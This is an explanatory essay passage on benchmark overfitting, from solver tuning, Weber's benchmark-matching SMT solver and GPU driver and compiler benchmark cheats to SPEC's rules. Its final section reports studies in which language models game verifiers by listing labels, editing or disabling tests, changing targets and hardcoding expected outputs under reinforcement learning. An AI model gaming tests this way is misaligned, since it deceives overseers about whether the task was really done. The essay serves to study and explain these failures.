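Other tables cannot be reduced to a short rule. The Unicode standard assigns a number to each of more than 150,000 characters from the world's writing systems. It records whether each one is a letter, a digit or a punctuation mark, and which capital letter corresponds to which small one. Programmers can compress the data where neighbouring characters share a property, but much of it reflects the history of writing systems and the decisions of a committee, so a program given the correct entries for half of the characters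 could not reliably infer the rest. A correct implementation has to include the published data, and a synthesizer limited to short programs would get many characters wrong.

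## Tuning solvers to a fixed set of instances

A solver is a program for a class of hard problems, and each problem it receives is an instance. Developers chose many of the numbers inside solvers by trying several values and keeping the ones that ran fastest, whereas the Unicode tables come from a published standard.

In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, an instance is a set of conditions such as "x1 or not x2". The solver determines whether any assignment of true or false to the variables meets all of them. Most modern SAT solvers guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and back up when they reach a contradiction, called a conflict. They also record a new condition that rules out the combination of values that led to the conflict. The developer has to decide how the solver picks the next variable, how long it keeps the recorded conditions, and how many conflicts it allows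 before a restart, which discards the guesses but keeps the recorded conditions.

Rules for making such choices are called heuristics. In a correctly written solver, they affect the running time but not the answer. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) reports that the SAT solver Riss has 214 parameters, which allow about 10^86 combinations, and that another solver, Lingeling, has more than 300 parameters.

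Solvers for integer programming (finding the best whole-number quantities under given limits) and for routing problems have similar settings. Developers can rarely predict from theory which setting will be fastest, so they measure. They often use shared collections of instances, such as MIPLIB for integer programming and TSPLIB for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities). A shared collection makes results comparable, but it also means everyone tunes on the same instances.

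### Hooker's objection

In *Testing Heuristics: We Have It All Wrong*, Hooker (1995) compared most experiments on heuristic algorithms to track meets. A researcher invents an algorithm, races it against known ones on standard problems, and publishes if it wins. Hooker asked how much tuning is legitimate, and whether the researcher must tune the rival programs too. Running every program on its default settings doesn't solve the problem, because no developer would choose defaults that do badly on the accepted benchmarks.

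The collections also become biased without anyone cheating. Problems usually first appear in a paper about an algorithm that solves them well. Once researchers accept these problems as standard, an algorithm with different strengths looks poor and may never be published. Hooker argues that researchers then begin to design algorithms to suit the problems.

Hooker's main complaint was that a race can show which program is faster but not why, because the programs differ in too many ways. The alternative is a controlled experiment, such as one Hooker describes in which the solvers differed only in their rule for choosing the next variable. One hypothesis was that good rules leave subproblems that are likely to be satisfiable, and another was that they simplify the subproblems as much as possible. The experiments refuted the first hypothesis and were consistent with the second. Judged by the usual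 standard of speed, the study contributed nothing, since other published solvers were faster.

Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995) proposed a milder remedy in *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*, a report dated a month after Hooker's. They recommended better planning, more extensive testing and full disclosure of the test conditions. Competition organizers Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) defend such contests in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, saying that they have spurred significant innovation. Hooker had partly conceded this, calling one series of challenges highly beneficial and accepting benchmarks as a way to test finished products.

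To make comparisons fair, Eggensperger and colleagues recommend tuning every solver, which is practical if a program does the tuning. This answers Hooker's question about the rival solvers, but automatic tuning doesn't explain why the settings it finds are good.

### Automated configuration

Algorithm configuration treats tuning as a search problem. Let Θ be the set of possible configurations, meaning complete choices of parameter values, and let π1 to πm be the training instances. If c(θ, π) is the cost of running configuration θ on instance π, the goal is to find the θ in Θ that minimizes:

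c(θ, π1) + c(θ, π2) + ... + c(θ, πm)

Tuning often aims to minimize running time, with a penalty for failure. Under a common measure called PAR10, a run that reaches the time limit counts as ten times the limit. With a limit of 300 seconds, a 20-second run, a 40-second run and a timeout average (20 + 40 + 3,000) / 3, or 1,020 seconds.

Trying all 10^86 configurations of Riss is impossible, so a program called a configurator samples them:

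1. It starts with a configuration, often the solver's default, as the best so far.
2. It proposes a challenger. ParamILS searches among configurations close to ones it has already tried. SMAC fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick promising configurations.
3. It runs the challenger on some of the training instances and rejects it early if it does badly. If the best configuration solves an instance in 10 seconds, for example, there is little point in letting the challenger run for 5,000.
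4. It keeps the better configuration and repeats until its time runs out.

The user then compares the final configuration with the default on test instances that the configurator never used. In one experiment, Eggensperger and colleagues used SMAC to tune 75 parameters of the solver Clasp on 484 instances of a chessboard puzzle called N-Rooks. The tuning also made Clasp much faster on the 351 test instances.

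### Over-tuning

Over-tuning is a gain on the training instances that disappears on the test instances. Ranking many configurations by their training scores and again by their test scores is one way to assess the risk. For Clasp on N-Rooks, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.99, where 1 means identical, so a configuration that did best in training would almost certainly do well in the test.

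Eggensperger and colleagues also reconstructed another group's experiment with Lingeling on a mixture of industrial problems. SMAC made the solver faster on the training set but not on the test set, and the correlation for the tuned configurations was only 0.15. This was partly because the original researchers had trained on the easier instances and put in the test set those that their reference solvers couldn't finish.

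The split less easily explains a third case, because all the instances came from one family, a problem about binary sequences. At first, tuning made Clasp slower even on the training set, because SMAC evaluated configurations on unrepresentative subsets. With twice as many runs and five times the time budget, the training score improved slightly but the test score did not.

Many solvers make random choices determined by a starting number called the seed, and a solver can be over-tuned to that seed. When SMAC tuned a solver on one instance with one seed, it got the best training score of any method tried, but the advantage disappeared on the same instance with other seeds.

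Tuning can also favor settings that trigger bugs. In 2012 the researchers tuned the solver Glucose for speed and seemed to have set a record. But the winning configuration had triggered a bug that made Glucose report some satisfiable instances as unsatisfiable, which saved the time needed to solve them. This happened unintentionally, because the configurator was minimizing time and nothing checked the answers. Eggensperger and colleagues therefore recommend checking every answer during tuning.

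They also suggest that 50 very similar training instances may be enough, but that a varied collection needs at least 300 and preferably more than 1,000. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) leaves out families with fewer than twenty instances as a similar precaution.

### Tuning compared with looking up answers

Suppose a SAT solver contains this line:

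```python
RESTART_INTERVAL = 50  # conflicts between restarts
```

A developer who works on hardware verification might choose 50 because frequent restarts are known to suit that family of formulas. Customers will bring more formulas from the same family, and the setting should help with those too. Specializing the solver is ordinary engineering, provided the developer says what it is specialized for.

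Another developer might try every interval from 1 to 1,000 on 200 published instances and keep 50 because it scored best. The line of code is the same and the setting may be just as good, but the top score is poor evidence for it, because with 1,000 candidates, one would probably come out ahead by luck even if the interval made no real difference. The developer needs fresh instances to find out how much of the gain is real. This kind of search is common and usually permitted. SPEC, which publishes processor benchmarks, similarly allows testers to search for the best compiler flags. If the gain was luck, the solver is slower than advertised, but its answers are still right.

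A third developer could store the answers themselves:

```python
def solve(formula):
    key = fingerprint(formula)
    if key in KNOWN:
        return KNOWN[key]     # stored "sat" or "unsat"
    return search(formula)
```

Like the prime program with a branch for 7919, this solver gives correct answers on every instance, but its speed on the 200 published instances does not indicate its speed on others.

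The restart interval differs from the table in how much information it stores. Choosing one of 1,000 intervals takes about 10 bits, while 200 yes-or-no answers can take 200 bits, so the interval cannot contain the answers. A full configuration of Riss takes about 286 bits. Its parameters control a search and offer no obvious way to encode particular answers, but they allow far more over-tuning than a single number does.

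### New instances

The most direct countermeasure is to test solvers on instances that their developers haven't seen. According to SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each team in the 2026 main track had to submit 20 instances that had not appeared in earlier competitions. At least ten had to be too hard for the older solver MiniSat to solve in a minute but solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. SAT Competition (2026) scheduled the instance deadline for 19 April and the solver deadline for a week later.

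Each team still knows its own 20 instances and could tune for them. CRIL, a French research centre, runs a contest for a related class of problems and limits any one submitter's new instances to 5% of a track's selection. The rules on Termination Portal, for a contest between programs that prove that other programs stop, require each participant to submit 5 to 20 new secret benchmarks.

Another SAT Competition rule makes stored answers much less useful. A solver that reports "satisfiable" must print values for the variables, and in the main track a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" must supply a proof. A wrong answer or proof disqualifies the solver. A cheating solver would therefore have to store a whole proof for each unsatisfiable instance instead of one bit, and proofs can be enormous. The same rule would have exposed the Glucose bug.

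Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT with arithmetic and other kinds of data, so a condition might be x > 0. The SMT competition instead draws its instances from a public library. In 2026, according to Winterer and colleagues, it used the previous year's release so that all entrants had the same exposure to the instances. If a category has more than 1,000 instances, the organizers select 500 + (n − 1,000)/10 of them, where n is the total. For example, they select 1,500 out of 11,000. They include at least one instance from each new family and choose the rest at random.

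Nobody can predict which instances will be selected when submitting a solver, because the random seed combines numbers that entrants supply with the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index after the deadline. This prevents developers from tuning to the selected instances alone, but they can still tune to the library as a whole. In the main single-answer track, a solver only has to print "sat" or "unsat", so a table of stored answers would be small.

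### What scrambling prevents

To make such a table harder to use, the SMT competition scrambles each instance. Weber, in *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks*, explains the method used from 2011 to 2015. The scrambler removes comments, replaces names with x1, x2 and so on, shuffles the conditions, and randomly swaps the sides of sums and inequalities. In ordinary notation, part of Weber's example looks like this:

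```text
Original:              Scrambled:
x > 0                  x2 * 2 < x1(x2, x2)
f(x, x) > 2 * x        x2 > 0
```

The answer is unchanged, but a solver that searches the library for this exact text will find nothing.

Weber showed that the protection was weak. The scrambler numbered the names in the order they appeared in the original file, so f always became x1 and x always became x2. A cheating solver could number the names in every library file the same way and then sort the conditions and the parts of each expression. If it sorted the scrambled file by the same rules, the two versions would match.

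Weber built this solver and ran it on all 154,238 instances from the main track of the 2015 competition. It answered every one correctly in a total of 7,729 seconds. Using the fastest genuine solver for each instance took a total of 1,721,874 seconds and left 482 instances unsolved.

Weber's improved scrambler also assigns the new names at random. Matching a scrambled file to its original is then as hard, in general, as deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. No known algorithm always does this quickly, but many cases are easy, and Weber warned that most of the library might be among them. A cheat might not need an exact match, because scrambling is supposed to preserve an instance's size and structure. The numbers of variables and conditions could therefore narrow the search to a few library files, which might all have the same answer.

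Scrambling does not prevent tuning. Ideally it has no effect on solving time, so a restart interval that is fastest on the library's original files should also be fastest on the scrambled ones. Scrambling can, however, expose a solver that was fast only because of the order of the conditions in a file. In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, Biere and Heule (2019) revisited scrambling for SAT to make comparisons more robust, and noted that researchers rarely use cross-validation or other protections against overfitting.

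The competition therefore also bans solvers from using previously determined features of an instance's text to identify it, and Winterer and colleagues call any violation cheating. Weber had no reason to think anyone had cheated, since winners gain little beyond their colleagues' respect and most of the solvers were open source.

The rule depends on what the solver does with the sorted file, because sorting has legitimate uses. Weber's program found 119 library instances with no recorded answer that matched instances with a known answer. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) describes rewriting inputs into a standard form so that small changes to a user's file don't cause large changes in running time.

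### Solvers evolved by language models

Language models can now rewrite a solver's heuristics, which gives tuning far more freedom than adjusting a list of parameters. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language models repeatedly revise an entire SAT solver. The system started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and ran for 70 rounds, using only the 2024 instances for feedback. Automatic checks removed faulty versions, including four that gave invalid answers or proofs.

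The researchers then ran the evolved solvers on the 2025 instances. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344, while the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. So at least some of the improvement carried over to instances outside the tuning set. However, the researchers ran this comparison themselves, and if they picked the three solvers by their 2025 scores, the lead is somewhat inflated. To avoid this, Eggensperger and colleagues advise choosing a single configuration on the training set before looking at the test set.

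The paper calls the 2025 winner, AE_kissat2025_MAB, human-designed. But *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers*, a description of that solver posted by the blogger 海阔凭鱼跃越 (2025), attributes it to a framework that uses language models and says the main change was to a function controlling restarts. If the description is accurate, the winner's official result is better evidence than SATLUTION's that such heuristics work on new instances, because the competition's organizers selected the instances and ran the solvers.

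## Optimizations that recognize a benchmark, and SPEC's rule against them

Weber built a solver that recognized competition instances, but only to show that it was possible. Some makers of graphics cards and processors have released software that recognized a benchmark or was specially tuned to one. This made their hardware look faster than it was on other programs.

### Graphics drivers

A graphics driver is the software that carries out a program's drawing commands on the graphics card. In 2001 ATI's drivers checked whether the game Quake III was running. When it was, they reduced the quality of its textures, the images that cover surfaces, so that the game could run at more frames per second. *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (The Register, 2001) reports that ATI told nobody until it was challenged.

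The website HardOCP exposed the trick by renaming the game. The Slashdot post *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?*, by alrz1, describes a program that changed every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack". The renamed game ran about 15% slower on the same computer with the same drivers. It also looked better, because the drivers now treated it like any other program.

Alrz1 thought the tuning was perfectly acceptable because Quake III was the biggest game on Windows. A driver setting for one game can help its players, as Microsoft's compatibility fixes did, and some players would give up sharp textures for speed. But ATI made that choice for them in secret, and reviewers were using Quake III to compare graphics cards. ATI later removed the texture reduction, and Weinand warned in *RADEON 8500* that scores from the older driver were not directly comparable with the new ones.

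Nobody plays 3DMark03, a benchmark that draws game-like scenes and scores the graphics card on its speed. In May 2003 its developer, Futuremark, investigated complaints about Nvidia's drivers. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) confirmed that certain drivers seemed to detect parts of the benchmark. *Futuremark reports on Nvidia driver cheats*, a forum post that quotes the audit, describes two of the methods:

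- The driver recognized the loading screen and then ignored commands to clear the back buffer, the memory where the card prepares the next image. If the loading screen was drawn differently, the driver cleared the buffer as instructed.
- The driver recognized a vertex shader, a small program that positions shapes, in one of the test scenes. It then followed instructions stored in the driver about when to obey the clear command.

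Skipping the clear command saves work and is harmless if the next image covers the whole screen. That isn't guaranteed in general, but Nvidia's engineers could find out in advance what 3DMark03 would draw.

Futuremark released a patch that prevented the drivers from identifying the benchmark, GameSpot reported. On a GeForce FX 5900 Ultra, the score fell from 5,806 to 4,679, according to *theinq nvidia cries foul as hand caught in cookie jar*, a forum copy of a news article. The original score was 24.1% too high, which matches the largest gain that The Register (2003) gives for the eight cheats Futuremark found. ATI's score also dropped, but by much less. The company promised to remove its own changes, according to The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03*.

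Within weeks, Futuremark and Nvidia issued a joint statement. Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims* quotes Futuremark as now calling the driver's design "an application-specific optimisation and not a cheat". The new wording did not make the old scores a better guide to performance in other programs. Futuremark's published guidelines for driver makers are stricter. They prohibit drivers from detecting 3DMark, directly or indirectly, unless Futuremark approves the detection to fix a specified hardware error. Futuremark accepted that replacing a program's instructions might be fine for games, but said that in a benchmark it brought no benefit and only manipulated the test.

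### Intel's compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) distributes its processor benchmarks as source code. Testers choose a compiler to translate it into machine instructions, so the score depends on the compiler as well as the processor. In February 2024, ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* reported that SPEC had added a warning to many results obtained with Intel's compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the total at more than 2,600.

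The warning appears, for example, on an HPE server's result in SPEC (2023). SPEC had ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a narrowly applicable change that sped up one benchmark, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC kept the old results for historical reference but said it would publish no new ones that used the optimization. Tom's Hardware lists compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 as affected, and an xFusion server result in SPEC (2023) that used version 2023.0 has the same warning.

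Estimates of the effect come from outside SPEC. Morphy, in *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, reports that Michael Larabel of the website Phoronix put it at 9% for the speed score, which measures how long one copy of each program takes. For the rate score, which measures how much work many copies get through together, he put it at about 4%. These are changes in a score that combines ten benchmarks by taking their geometric mean:

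score = (r1 × r2 × ... × r10)^(1/10)

Here r1 to r10 are the results of the individual benchmarks. If only xalancbmk changed, a 4% rise in the rate score would require it to become about 1.5 times as fast, because 1.04^10 is 1.48. A 9% rise in the speed score would require it to become about 2.4 times as fast.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared the HPE result with one for a Dell server that had newer, slightly faster processors and a compiler without the optimization. The Dell server was faster on nine of the ten benchmarks and clearly slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the compiler's effect, but it is hard to explain why the Dell server was slower only on xalancbmk if the optimization made no difference.

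The optimized program still gave correct answers, at least on the benchmark's data, since SPEC requires every program's output to match the expected output within a set tolerance. The score was misleading because a buyer would expect a similar gain on other programs. SPEC's warning didn't describe the optimization, so outsiders can't judge exactly how narrow it was. One ServeTheHome reader suggested that other document converters might contain similar code and benefit too, but admitted they had no evidence.

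### How SPEC defines a benchmark special

The run rules for SPEC CPU 2026, the successor to CPU 2017, ban what SPEC calls benchmark specials. Rule 1.4.2 defines these as performance methods that are "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" and do not reasonably apply to independently written code in real programs, meaning production-quality software that people widely use for practical work.

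For compilers, a performance method means a single optimization, together with the checks for whether applying it is correct and worthwhile. This definition makes it harder for a vendor to defend a benchmark special by bundling it with a useful optimization.

The rule has four tests. Under Test A, a method is a benchmark special if somebody demonstrates any of these:

1. It detects a benchmark from SPEC-specific information, such as a name, file path or symbol (the name of a function or variable).
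2. The compiler contains parts of a benchmark's source code, input or output files, or intermediate representation, which is the compiler's internal version of a program.
3. It depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

ATI's check for Quake III was the first kind of detection, although Quake III isn't a SPEC benchmark. The third condition covers the fault SPEC found in Intel's compiler.

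A method passes Test B if someone shows that it takes effect on at least one independently written piece of a real program and makes that piece more than 1.75% faster. The comparison is between the median of ten runs with the method on and the median of ten with it off. The prime program's branch for 7919 would fail this test.

| Test A demonstrated | Test B demonstrated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Benchmark special |
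| No | Yes | Not a benchmark special |
| Yes | Yes | Tests C and D decide |
| No | No | Tests C and D decide |

Test C lists signs that a method is a benchmark special, such as conditions so specific that no real program would reasonably meet them. Test D lists signs that it isn't, such as suiting a common class of programs, speeding up very different pieces of code, or already being part of a community-developed compiler. Another such sign is a gain of more than 1.75% on any program, with real programs given the most weight and specially written demonstrations the least. SPEC's committee can still review edge cases in which Test A or B seems to give the wrong answer.

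### What the rule allows

Test A still allows testers to use the benchmarks to search for the fastest compiler flags (settings that control optimization), a practice SPEC calls flag mining. This risks over-tuning, but customers can search for good flags for their own programs in the same way. SPEC limits the practice by requiring the "base" score to use the same optimization flags for every benchmark in a suite written in the same language. The optional "peak" score allows different flags for each benchmark.

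A compiled program may also check the hardware while it runs, such as whether the processor has a particular instruction. It may use mathematical identities too. For example, it can check whether y is 1 before computing x × y and, if it is, return x without multiplying, which is correct for every x.

The last exemption is for feedback-directed optimization. The compiler builds a program, records which parts run most often on sample data, and uses those records to build a faster version. SPEC allows this only for the peak score, and only with the training input it supplies. The timed run uses different data, so any speedup has to carry over to input the compiler didn't use.

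Magic numbers, which are constants inside an optimization such as the loop length at which it switches on, get closer attention, and SPEC's definition explicitly includes them. A compiler developer could choose one by timing SPEC's benchmarks. The exemption for flag mining would not cover this because it applies to settings in the tester's configuration file. Under Test D, a magic number looks acceptable if a similar value would be close to the best choice for at least one real program. This indicator is about how well the number works outside the benchmarks, while Test A's third condition is about where the information came from.

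### Two invented optimizations

Suppose a compiler finds this loop, which adds up whole numbers:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    total += a[i];
```

If there are at least 32 numbers, the compiled program adds eight at a time. Otherwise, it adds them one by one. The developer chose 32 by timing several programs outside the SPEC suites.

Nobody can show that Test A is met, because the compiler doesn't look for a benchmark, contain benchmark code, or use information from a benchmark. For Test B, the developer runs an independently written accounting program. Its median time falls from 40.0 seconds to 39.0, a speedup of about 2.6%, so the optimization passes.

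Now suppose one of the benchmarks calculates CRC-32 checksums with this loop:

```c
for (k = 0; k < 8; k++)
    c = (c & 1) ? 0xEDB88320 ^ (c >> 1) : c >> 1;
```

A compiler developer copies the loop from the benchmark into the compiler as a pattern. Whenever the compiler finds an exact match, it replaces the eight steps with one lookup in the 256-entry CRC-32 table. The result is the same for every value of c.

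The compiler now contains part of the benchmark's source code, so the optimization meets Test A's second condition. But the loop is a standard way to compute the checksum, and an independently written file-archiving program contains the same loop. If that program runs 6% faster, the optimization also meets Test B. The committee therefore has to consider Tests C and D.

The exact match counts against the optimization, because a programmer who wrote the loop to count down from 8 would get no benefit, although the calculation is the same. In its favour, many archive programs compute CRC-32, and at least one of them gains far more than 1.75%. The constant edb88320 comes from the definition of the checksum, so it isn't suspicious. SPEC doesn't say how many signs of either kind are enough, so two committees could reasonably disagree.

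The developer could avoid the dispute by replacing the copied pattern with a check, based on the definition of CRC-32, that recognizes the calculation however a programmer writes it. The benchmark would run just as fast, and more real programs would benefit.

### Using the rule on model-written code

SPEC's rule depends on a kind of review that model-written code may not get. SPEC must be able to review the source code, build scripts and inputs of any program used as evidence. A grader usually has the model's source code too, but an automatic test suite only runs the code, so a person or another tool has to read it to find a copied answer.

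Test B also needs an independent program in which the method can take effect. Compiler developers can find one in the huge amount of existing software, but a function that a model has just written for one task may have no other users. The nearest substitute is a set of inputs the model hasn't seen. The grader also needs a way to switch off the suspicious part, which is impossible for something like the full table of primes.

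Tests C and D require people to judge what would reasonably apply to real programs. SPEC has a committee for this, which can ask a vendor to make an optimization more general. When an automatic grader scores thousands of submissions, people cannot discuss each one.

Even SPEC's rules rely partly on testers being honest. SPEC has no independent auditor, although other members of the industry review results before it publishes them. HPE ran its tests in March 2023, nearly a year before ServeTheHome reported the warnings. By then, Intel had released a compiler version without the optimization.

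## How reinforcement learning comes to reward hardcoding

A compiler developer who tunes for a benchmark has to write the special code on purpose. Reinforcement learning can produce hardcoded answers that nobody planned. The model only has to write one occasionally, and the tests have to accept it. A typical training step for code works like this:

1. The model writes several programs for the same task. It chooses its words partly at random, so the programs differ.
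2. The verifier runs the tests and gives each program a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make programs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each program a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

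Suppose the model writes eight programs. Seven are genuine attempts with small bugs, and the eighth just returns the answers the tests expect. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the hardcoded program gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each genuine attempt gets about −0.38. The training step makes the hardcoded program more likely and the other seven less likely, even though each of those may have been one correction away from working. If a genuine attempt had also passed, it would have received the same advantage as the hardcoded program.

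### When honest passes are rare

The effect of many such steps depends on how often the model can solve the task honestly. As a simplification, suppose each round of training doubles the odds of every passing program relative to the failing ones. Here is what ten rounds do to a hard task and an easy one, if the model starts out hardcoding 4% of its programs for each:

| | Hard task, before | Hard task, after | Easy task, before | Easy task, after |
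|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 1% | 20% | 60% | 94% |
| Hardcoded pass | 4% | 79% | 4% | 6% |
| Fail | 95% | 2% | 36% | Under 0.1% |

On the hard task, training raises the pass rate from 5% to 98%, but four out of five passing programs are hardcoded, the same proportion as before training. The proportion stays the same because training moves probability from failing programs to passing ones in proportion to how likely each passing program already was.

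Real training varies more from step to step because each step uses only a small group of programs. With groups of eight, about 34% of the first groups for the hard task contain a passing program. In 77% of those, every passing program is hardcoded, so the step reinforces only hardcoding. For the easy task, the only passing programs are hardcoded in about one group in 2,700.

Training on one task also affects how the model approaches others. An honest solution to the prime task does little to help the model compute integrals, but copying the expected answers works on any task where the model can see the tests. If the model generalizes the habit of copying, each success makes hardcoding more likely on the next task.

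### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied tasks in which it is easy to distinguish a general rule from a list of stored answers. Each task describes several trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels. In a tiny example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct answer is:

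```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C that is red. Some models listed the labels instead:

```prolog
eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).
```

Helff and colleagues call a verifier extensional if it checks only whether the labels are correct. Such a verifier accepts both answers, but the task is to find the underlying pattern, and the list cannot classify any train that isn't on it.

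To catch such lists, the researchers rename everything in the task without changing its logic. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red. The rule still gives the right labels, while the list fails because it doesn't contain t1. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one. This check needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose internals are private. However, it would miss an answer that identified each train by its full description instead of its name, since that answer would pass both versions.

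The check also catches lists written as rules. One answer from GPT-5 began like a proper rule, but its condition was that the train had one of several individually named cars.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. In the table, "effort" is the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Hard tasks solved | Shortcuts in 250 hard tasks | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks |
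|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and three Ministral 3 models | 1% to 7% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 nano fits the pattern in the numerical example. It hardly ever found the rule for hard tasks and took a shortcut on nearly three quarters of them. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o solved even fewer hard tasks and never took a shortcut. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort.

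The researchers attribute the difference to RLVR, because none of the models trained without it took shortcuts. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and because OLMo 3, whose developers used RLVR, took no shortcuts at either size tested. The comparison between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 is more informative, because 3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and took 13 shortcuts.

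The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. The extensional verifier rewarded one copy, and the verifier that renames the trains rewarded the other. Throughout both runs, they recorded the reward that each verifier would have given, up to 10.

With the extensional verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the other levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the verifier differed, the extensional reward probably caused the shortcuts. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't establish how often this happens elsewhere.

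### A few bad examples before training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes displays it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) investigated how a model might pick up a habit before reinforcement learning begins. Their tasks come from the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 3 and 7 and the target is 13, one answer is 2 × 3 + 7.

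The model receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It could change the target to 12 and answer 2 + 3 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle, so they know when the model has cheated.

Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, frequently written by a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Without being asked to, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

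Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on data with about 1% bad examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. These models started with cheating rates near zero, but several were cheating within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 96%. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

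For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other treatment they tried. Both runs had the loophole, so for this model the difference came from the cheating examples.

The examples also influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target number. Neither method is hardcoding, but the models started hardcoding when the researchers moved them to HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The models could see up to three tests per task, and another language model looked for solutions that copied values from those tests or returned a constant. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged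 by that language model rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B.

These figures are the closest to a rate for hardcoding alone, but they leave out programs that failed the visible tests. They also depend on the language model's judgement, which agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers. In this case, the models had apparently learned something broader than one trick with a test file.

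Reducing the reward for detected cheating made it less common. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest penalty cut the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Even then, a cheating program received a reward of 0.25 and an honest failure received none, so cheating still increased the model's reward whenever it couldn't find a real solution. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reused Countdown-Code with cheating in 10% of the demonstrations. Models trained with ordinary RLVR again learned the exploit quickly, while those trained with a method that combined test rewards with human demonstrations solved more puzzles and cheated very little.

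### When the reward for wrong programs has little effect

Weak tests don't always lead to more cheating. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied wrong programs that pass a real test suite by accident. A verifier's random mistakes would tend to average out over training, but a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so it could keep reinforcing the same error.

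Zhang preregistered the main experiment's hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The experiment used 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. One group of models received rewards based on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on a newer set with about 105 per task. Both groups started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained for 400 steps, with five runs each.

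Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and noted which passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. This identified 77 leaky tasks. During training on the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for these tasks failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% for the remaining tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs and judged 48% to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, including faults in the newer tests.

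Despite this, the weak tests did little measurable harm. On 292 other tasks, the models trained with the newer tests passed 0.20 percentage points more often than those trained with the weak tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The whole interval is well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests didn't grow during training, and in two other model families it hadn't grown after 800 steps.

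Wrong programs can become more common during training even if their share of passing programs stays flat. In the numerical example, hardcoded programs make up 80% of passes throughout, while their frequency among all programs rises from 4% to 79%. In one of the 800-step experiments, one of Zhang's estimates showed a rise in the overall frequency of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests, but another was compatible with no change.

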